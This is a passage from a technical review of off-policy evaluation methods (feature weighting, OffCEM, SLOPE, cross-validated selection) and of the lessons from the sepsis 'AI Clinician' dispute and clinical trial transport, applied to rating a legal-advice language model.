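| Importance weighting | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Outcome model alone | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Doubly robust | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

With 300,000 records, shrinking the weights gave the lowest error in both campaigns. With 10,000 records from the men's campaign, every method did worse than assuming no change. Those records contain only about 67 clicks, so an evaluator estimating a violation rate of 0.5% from a few thousand ratings should expect similar trouble. The best estimator also changed with the sample size. In the men's campaign, the outcome model alone was best with 10,000 records and close to worst with 300,000.

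### Weighting features instead of actions

A shop with thousands of products can't show each of them often enough to estimate its value separately. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, give weights to features of an item, such as its category or brand, instead of to the item itself. If e stands for the features of item a, the weight is

$$w(x,e) = \frac{\sum_a p(e \mid x,a)\,\pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_a p(e \mid x,a)\,\pi_0(a \mid x)},$$

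or how much more often the new system shows something with those features than the old one did. The old system need never have shown a particular item, as long as it showed items with the same features. The estimate is unbiased under the *no direct effect* assumption, which means that, for a given user, the features carry the item's whole effect on the label.

An example with two language models shows both the gain and the risk. Suppose each model can answer a client's question in one of three ways, and the only feature is whether the answer is brief or detailed.

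| Answer | Old model | New model | Weight on the answer | Weight on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B (detailed) | 38% | 40% | 1.05 | 2 |
| C (detailed) | 2% | 40% | 20 | 2 |

If people accept 50% of the brief answers and 80% of both detailed ones, the new model's value is 0.74. With 1,000 ratings of the old model's answers, weighting by answer gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.079. Weighting by feature reduces the standard error to 0.028, because no rating then has a weight above 2.

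Now suppose answer C gives the wrong deadline and people accept it only 30% of the time. The new model's value falls to 0.54, but the feature-weighted estimate averages 0.72 because nearly all the detailed answers in the log are B. In this example, with 1,000 ratings, weighting by feature has the lower total error if the acceptance rates of B and C differ by less than about 18 percentage points. With 10,000 ratings, the limit falls to about 6 points.

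Saito and Joachims confirmed the gain in simulations with 10,000 records. The mean squared error of ordinary weighting was 1.4 times that of feature weighting with 10 actions and 12 times with 5,000 actions. Feature weighting's error was lowest when they hid 4 of the 20 relevant features, because the drop in variance outweighed the added bias. On the Open Bandit Dataset, feature weighting was more accurate than ordinary weighting in about 80% of runs when an automatic method chose the features, but no more accurate when all the features were used.

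Evaluators can apply the idea to text without calculating token probabilities. If the old model still runs, they can sample answers from both models and count how often each feature occurs. The hard part is finding features that capture what a lawyer would object to. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes features from the intermediate outputs of a model trained to predict the reward. A judge model's intermediate outputs could also work, but they would still miss any feature the judge ignores. The distance-based weights of Xiang and colleagues involve a similar compromise.

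#### Correcting for differences within a group

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023) introduces OffCEM, a method that relaxes the no-direct-effect assumption. OffCEM sorts actions into groups and uses the doubly robust formula with weights on the groups. The weights correct the outcome model's average error in each group, and the model accounts for differences between actions in the same group. The estimate is unbiased if the model gets those differences right (*local correctness*), even if all its predictions for a group are too high.

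In the example, suppose a judge predicts acceptance rates of 60% for A, 90% for B and 40% for C, each 10 points too high. The direct estimate is 0.64, and the correction lowers it to the true value of 0.54. If the judge instead fails to detect the wrong deadline and predicts 80% for both B and C, OffCEM returns 0.72, as feature weighting did.

In simulations with 4,000 actions, OffCEM's mean squared error was 8% of ordinary weighting's and 11% of the standard doubly robust estimator's. It also had the lowest error on two classification datasets with thousands of labels. The researchers assigned these labels to groups at random, so much of OffCEM's advantage there must have come from having fewer distinct weights, not from well-chosen groups. None of these tests involved free text.

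### Choosing an estimator from the data

The best estimator depends on the data, so researchers have looked for ways to choose one without knowing the true value. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) proposes a method called SLOPE. The evaluator lists the candidates from least to most biased, with random error falling along the list, and gives each an interval twice as wide as its usual confidence interval. SLOPE selects the candidate furthest down the list for which its interval and all earlier ones have at least one value in common.

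The table applies this to the legal example, assuming that each estimate equals its average and using 95% confidence intervals before doubling.

| Weights | Estimate | Interval, 1,000 ratings | Interval, 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 0.72 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.67–0.77 |
| Clipped at 8 | 0.73 | 0.60–0.86 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.86 | 0.73–0.79 |
| None | 0.86 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.85–0.87 |

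With 1,000 ratings, all four intervals overlap between 0.82 and 0.86, so SLOPE selects the unweighted average, the worst of the four estimates. With 10,000 ratings, it selects clipping at 5, whose estimate is still 0.04 too high. Su and colleagues prove that SLOPE's error is at most a constant times the best achievable sum of bias and random error. In the legal example with 1,000 ratings, that limit exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. SLOPE did well in their experiments, but with small samples it can select a precise estimate that is badly biased.

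The evaluator also has to know how the candidates rank by bias, which is hard when they are different kinds of estimator. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024) avoid this requirement in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*. They repeatedly split the log in two, calculate each candidate on one part, and compare it with an unbiased estimate, such as plain importance weighting, from the other. They choose the candidate with the smallest average squared difference, with an adjustment to avoid choosing one that did well by chance.

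Su and colleagues argued that cross-validation fails here because no available yardstick is both unbiased and precise. Cief and colleagues reply that averaging over many splits makes up for a noisy yardstick, and their method was more accurate than earlier ones on nine datasets. But every split comes from the same log, so if the log contains no answers typical of the new model, no split will contain any either. For language models, the method is therefore plausible for prompt weights but not for weights on whole responses. *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) instead trains a model to predict which estimator will suit a given problem.

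#### Judging an estimator by the models it selects

Two estimators with the same average error can have different consequences. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one estimator underrates some good systems and another overrates some bad ones. Both have the same mean squared error and rank correlation, and both rank the best system first. But only the estimator that overrates bad systems would lead people to test them live.

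SharpeRatio@k is calculated from the k systems an estimator ranks highest. It is the true value of the best of them minus the old system's value, divided by the standard deviation of the k true values. Suppose the current assistant has a value of 0.72, and two estimators are each used to select three candidates for a pilot. If the first estimator's candidates have true values of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.74, its ratio is 3.2. If the second's have true values of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, its ratio is 0.6.

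The idea suits language models, but the standard deviation also penalises a candidate that is unusually good. For a safety decision, the violation rate of the worst candidate in the pilot would measure risk more directly. Both measures require the true values, so researchers can calculate them only in simulations or after live tests.

### Choosing models and prompts

Logs from language models often lack the random choices that make these methods work, because users pick the model themselves. Suppose two models are equally good, and half of users accept 90% of answers from either one while the other half accept 60%. If 80% of the lenient users and 20% of the strict ones choose the first model, its acceptance rate in the log is 84%, compared with 66% for the second.

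*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a small experiment with randomly assigned models can remove the bias that arises when users choose their own model. The evaluator uses the experiment to learn how users score a given answer when they didn't choose the model, then runs each model on stored prompts and applies that scoring rule to the new answers. The comparison is valid without the large log of user choices, but the log can make the estimates more precise. In tests on summarisation and coding, none of six ways of using the log was best in every case.

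The proof applies to single replies whose content depends on the user only through what the prompt records. It also assumes that the target prompts come from the same population as those in the experiment. The legal service therefore couldn't use a randomized experiment in general chat to learn how lawyers judge answers about evictions.

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses logged feedback to learn which prompt suits a user or situation. The logs show a reaction only to the prompt that was used. The method compares prompts by the sentences they produce, so feedback on one prompt can inform the choice of another that produces similar text.

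*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) presents a method that learns from the context, the text and the reward without knowing which prompt produced the text. It was tested on 10,000 logged sentences that Mistral-7B wrote about films, but the rewards came from a simulator trained on real users' ratings. The result is evidence that the method can learn from generated text, but it doesn't show that real readers would prefer the method's choices. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* also treats the logging model as unknown, and simulates what a new agent would experience instead of calculating importance weights.

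### Fast clicks and slow verdicts

Recommender systems get clicks for free and within seconds. ZOZOTOWN recorded nearly two million recommendations a day in its largest campaign. A lawyer who checks 100 answers a day would need 100 working days to label 10,000. Client ratings would arrive faster, but they don't reliably show whether an answer is correct. A client may be pleased with a clear answer that gives the wrong deadline, and discover the mistake only after missing the deadline.

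A company can still randomise which model or prompt answers, then ask experts to label a random sample of the results. This keeps the main benefit of exploration traffic at a cost the company can control. However, it doesn't produce enough labels to detect the 1% changes that Criteo wanted to detect. Even with 10,000 expert labels per model, the difference between two models with values near 0.72 would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points.

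Model developers can also compare forecasts with outcomes, as OpenAI has begun to do for its releases. Building a track record will take them longer than it took Criteo. A developer with four releases a year would need almost ten years to collect 39 comparisons, and the models, users and graders would change in the meantime.

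## Lessons from clinical research

Hospitals keep long-term records of the treatments patients received and whether they survived. Researchers have used these records to estimate how a new treatment rule would perform, but they can't test the rule live as readily as Criteo could, because a bad rule might kill patients. A dispute over one such estimate, for sepsis treatment, led to several checks that language-model evaluators can copy. Clinical researchers also have methods for applying a trial's result to a different population, a problem closer to the legal service's.

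### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but disagree about the best doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to derive a dosing rule, the "AI Clinician", from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at one US teaching hospital.

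The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour intervals and assigned the patient's condition in each interval to one of 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two drugs gave 25 possible treatments. Survival for 90 days scored +100 and death scored −100. The algorithm estimated how patients moved between states under each treatment, then chose the treatment with the highest expected total score in each state.

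The researchers estimated the rule's value using self-normalised importance weights. They built 500 versions of the rule, chose one using held-out patients from the same hospital, and tested it on about 79,000 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The median estimate there was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Without a discount for later outcomes, these values would mean mortality of about 8% and 22%. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the rule recommended.

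### Few patients received the recommended treatment

If a rule recommends exactly one treatment in each state, a patient's weight falls to zero the first time the doctor does something else. If doctors agree with the rule half the time, about 125 of 1,000 patients who stay for three intervals keep a positive weight, but among 1,000 who stay for 13 intervals, the chance that even one does is only about one in eight. The estimate therefore depends mostly on patients with short stays.

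In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this with a similar rule they derived from the same hospital's records. Their co-authors included Komorowski and two others who had worked on the AI Clinician.

| Patients in the test data | Number | Average stay, in four-hour intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,855 | 13 |
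| Treated exactly as the learned rule recommends | 25 | 3.7 |
| Always given the doctors' most common treatment | 167 | 6 |

The result also depended on the estimator. Estimates without self-normalisation were often many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A self-normalised doubly robust estimator favoured the learned rule over the doctors. With self-normalised per-decision weights alone, the learned rule lost that advantage, and never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy.

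A policy of never treating anyone looks good because only untreated patients keep a positive weight, and most of them were not very ill. In principle, the few severely ill patients who went untreated should get very large weights and correct the estimate. If the sample contains no such patients, self-normalisation in effect assumes that severe cases turn out like mild ones, as it did with the missing contract reviews. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also warns that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could get a very high estimate, and does not use off-policy evaluation for this reason.

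Gottesman and colleagues also tested the other kind of evidence, the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. They drew the same graph with the recommendations replaced by random doses and by no treatment, and mortality was again lowest where actual and recommended doses agreed. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most recommended doses were close to zero on the graph's scale, so the patients with a large gap between actual and recommended doses were mainly those who were already very ill.

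### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

A doctor's choice of treatment may depend on something that also affects survival but isn't in the record. This is called *confounding*. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, where very sick patients may receive fluids earlier and still die more often. In an analysis that doesn't adjust properly for severity, the fluids would appear to cause the deaths.

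The reasons for some treatment decisions are hard to recover from measurements. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because the patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient has improved. Across studies, between 0% and 84% of intensive-care deaths follow a withdrawal of life support. The data used to derive treatment rules don't label the move to comfort care, so an algorithm can't distinguish it from an ordinary reduction in dose.

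Confounding can also produce statistically convincing results, because a p-value accounts only for random error. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared five families of algorithms and 14 ways of scoring outcomes on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. A standard outcome-model estimate showed a small improvement over the doctors' decisions (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration made the improvement look larger and much more certain (p = 0.0002). Rhee attributes these results to confounding in the outcome score, and the study found no overall improvement.

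### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original AI Clinician paper's results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the weighting used to evaluate the AI Clinician leaves out difficult cases. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it hardly affects the AI Clinician's estimate if the system would have treated the patient differently.

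They also built their own version using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. In one example, this version recommended no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. They also questioned the test on other hospitals' data. Patients who received much less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality in the original hospital's data, but not in the other hospitals' data.

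In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that fitting a different model to a small and unusual group of patients couldn't show whether their results were reproducible. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs uses only the healthiest patients. But they argued that the same bias doesn't favour the AI Clinician, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do.

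That addresses the objection that the AI Clinician scored well just by withholding treatment. But it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. In the 2018 analysis of a similar rule, the matched patients had unusually short stays.

Two of the other replies are also weaker than they first appear:

- In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. But if doctors choose it 5% of the time in each of three successive intervals, only about 1 patient in 8,000 receives all three recommended treatments.
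- A simulation based on the fitted model predicted mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. The simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatments, so this doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments that doctors seldom chose.

Komorowski and colleagues said of the difference between hospitals that the original test set was much smaller and its graph noisier. They added that the graph averages each patient's doses, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. This weakens Jeter and colleagues' objection, but also the graph as evidence for the AI Clinician.

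Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for use on patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as they arrive.

### Later evaluations

The AI Clinician's developers later tested its safety without relying on importance weights. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the data. The AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079 points, and a version retrained with penalties for these hazards would have made one at 18,929.

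This kind of check needs only the patient's recorded condition and the rule's recommendation, so it works no matter how rarely doctors made the same choice. But it covers only hazards the experts thought of, and some of the doctors' decisions that seem hazardous may have had good reasons that nobody recorded.

The same paper reports off-policy estimates of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, these would mean that almost every patient survives under the AI Clinician and half die under the doctors. But about a fifth of the patients in the original study died. The middle half of the repeated estimates for the AI Clinician all rounded to 99.5, so their spread did not reveal a problem.

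Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, examined whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments, where sepsis care often begins. According to the review *Beyond Prediction* (2025), fewer than 1% of the patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. The AI Clinician therefore lacked some of its inputs for almost every patient at the time when it would have been useful.

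*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial published in 2026, found that rules trained on data resampled to fixed intervals can adapt poorly to the irregular timing of real decisions. Standard retrospective tests can't detect this problem if the test data were resampled the same way.

### Checking the records behind an estimate

The 2019 guidelines advise readers to ask how many patient histories an estimate depends on, so researchers should report the effective sample size. The 2018 paper recommends looking at the whole distribution of weights and evaluating only rules that resemble current practice. It also suggests rules that offer doctors several reasonable treatments, because more of the old records then keep a positive weight.

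A further step is to read the most influential records. In 2020, Gottesman and other researchers proposed showing clinicians the records that most affect an estimate, so that they can spot errors and untypical cases. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises the idea as identifying time points with a high weight. For a self-normalised estimate, removing record i lowers the result by

$$\hat V - \hat V_{-i} = \frac{w_i\,(y_i-\hat V)}{W-w_i},$$

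where W is the total weight. A negative value means that the estimate rises.

In the legal example, the total weight W is about 1,000, and each conversation about multi-step advice has a weight of 10. Removing one unacceptable answer of this kind raises the estimate only from 0.720 to 0.727, so no single record matters much. But the 50 conversations about multi-step advice make up half the total weight, and a lawyer could read them all in a day. If 40 of them were about holidays, the estimate for eviction advice would depend on the other ten.

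The check is more urgent when one record carries most of the weight. In the sepsis study by Lee et al., one patient accounted for 63% of it. If an estimated survival rate of 80% relied as heavily on one patient, and that patient survived, removing the patient would lower the estimate to 46%.

Another easy check is to compare several estimators, as Gottesman and colleagues did. If the estimators disagree, at least one is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, because they may all use the same confounded records or data that lack the same kinds of case.

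Experts can also judge treatments that patients did not receive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts rated a grid of possible doses for each case, including doses nobody chose. In 2023, Tang and Wiens proposed combining such judgements with importance weighting. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 90 of 100 similar patients and B to the other ten, and the rule being evaluated always recommends B. Ordinary importance weighting uses only the ten patients who received B, but with expert estimates of how the other 90 would have done on B, those patients can contribute too.

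Tang and Wiens showed that adding these judgements as extra patients biases the estimate, because it changes the mix of cases. If experts judged the alternatives only for severe cases, for instance, severe cases would count twice. Their method divides each case's weight between the actual outcome and the judgements. The result still depends on whether experts can predict what would have happened.

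### Applying a trial's result to another population

In a randomised trial, chance determines who receives a treatment, so unrecorded reasons can't influence who gets it. The participants may still differ from the patients who will later receive the treatment. Elizabeth Stuart, Issa Dahabreh and other statisticians have developed methods that use a trial in one population to estimate a treatment's effect in another. These methods require the characteristics and outcomes of the trial's participants, but only the characteristics of the target population.

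Suppose 80% of the participants in a trial are under 65. The treatment lowers mortality by 10 percentage points in younger patients and by 2 points in older ones, so the average effect is 8.4 points. In the target population, only 30% of patients are under 65. If the effect in each age group is the same there, the average effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

The *participation model* estimates the probability s(x) that a person with characteristics x, drawn from the combined trial and target samples, comes from the trial. Each trial participant gets a weight of (1 − s(x))/s(x). Of the 900 older people in the two samples, 200 come from the trial and 700 from the target sample, so each older participant gets a weight of 700/200, or 3.5. Each younger participant gets 300/800, or 0.375. Apart from a constant, this is the same calculation as the prompt weight from a classifier.

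An outcome model instead predicts the result of each treatment for everyone in the target population. The doubly robust estimate of the average outcome under treatment t is

$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{n_T}\left[\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{target}} g_t(x_j) + \sum_{\substack{i\,\in\,\text{trial}\\ \text{received } t}} \frac{1-s(x_i)}{s(x_i)\,e_t}\,\bigl(y_i-g_t(x_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where g_t is the outcome model, n_T is the size of the target sample and e_t is the probability that the trial assigned treatment t. The estimated effect is the difference between two such averages.

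If the outcome model ignores age, it predicts an effect of 8.4 points for everyone. That is 1.6 points too low for younger patients and 6.4 too high for older ones. The weighted correction is 0.3 × 1.6 − 0.7 × 6.4 = −4, which lowers the estimate to the correct 4.4.

The trial's designers set e_t, just as a language-model team can record the probabilities it uses to assign prompts to models. But nobody sets s(x), and people who volunteer for trials may differ from other patients in ways that the records don't include, much as the volunteers whose conversations make up WildChat may differ from a lawyer's clients.

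An unmeasured difference cancels out of the estimated effect if it changes the outcome equally under both treatments. The same is true of comparisons between models, where the difference doesn't cancel if, for example, lawyers are stricter about one assistant's mistakes than the other's.

Stuart and colleagues proposed a partial test in 2011. Researchers weight the outcomes of the trial's control group, who didn't receive the new treatment, to match the target population, then compare the result with outcomes already recorded in that population. A mismatch shows that the weights don't account for something important. Before using the weights for a new assistant, an evaluator could run the same test on an older one that people have rated in both domains. The legal service has no such older assistant, and passing the test wouldn't show that people judge the new assistant's mistakes by the same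 standard.

### External validation and silent trials

*External validation* tests a fixed model on data from a new place. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used tool that warns hospitals about patients who may be developing sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, which means that the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

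If 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the tool would identify 23 of them, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms. Hospitals were already using it widely before this independent test showed how badly it could perform.

Some tools do better. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, reports that the warning system Sepsis Watch performed well in several health systems, but that such results are uncommon. The 2025 intensive-care review describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters with another warning system, TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because clinicians may have responded differently to different kinds of patient.

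A *silent trial* runs a tool on current patients without showing its output to the staff treating them. The AI Clinician's developers used this approach after the retrospective studies. The TrialX registry entry *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* explains that "shadow mode" lets researchers compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes how off-duty clinicians reviewed recommendations for batches of patient data, which also tested the connection to hospital records. The next stage was to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units.

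A silent trial can reveal missing data and obviously dangerous recommendations, but not whether the recommended doses would have improved survival, because the patients didn't receive them. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* therefore advises treating the outputs of most such algorithms as hypotheses and testing the algorithms prospectively before they guide treatment.

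### Why a model is easier to evaluate than a treatment

An evaluator can learn more from a silent trial of a language model than from one of a drug, because the model's answers can be rated without anyone acting on them. The legal service could run its assistant on each new question without showing clients the output, while staff continue to answer them, and then ask lawyers to rate the assistant's answers. If the lawyers rated 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. These ratings would be the first labels from the target domain, so the earlier estimate from old ratings is mainly useful for deciding whether the assistant is good enough to justify the lawyers' time. A silent trial wouldn't show how clients respond to the answers or what they ask next.

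Evaluators can also run two models on the same question, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Suppose two assistants have values of 0.72 and 0.76. If lawyers rate each assistant on a separate sample of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.044. If both assistants answer the same 200 questions and the verdicts differ on 12% of them, it falls to 0.024. The lawyers can also read the alternative answer, whereas Tang and Wiens need experts to imagine what an alternative treatment would have done.

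Unrecorded reasons for treatment are also less of a problem. A language model produces its response from the text and settings it receives, so a complete log contains everything that influenced the response apart from chance. Confounding returns if users choose the model, or if software sends difficult questions to a particular model for reasons that aren't logged.

These advantages hold only when the label is a judgment of the answer itself. If the legal service wants to know whether the assistant's advice helps tenants keep their homes, it faces the same problem as the hospitals, because each tenant can act on only one answer and those who follow the advice may differ from those who don't.
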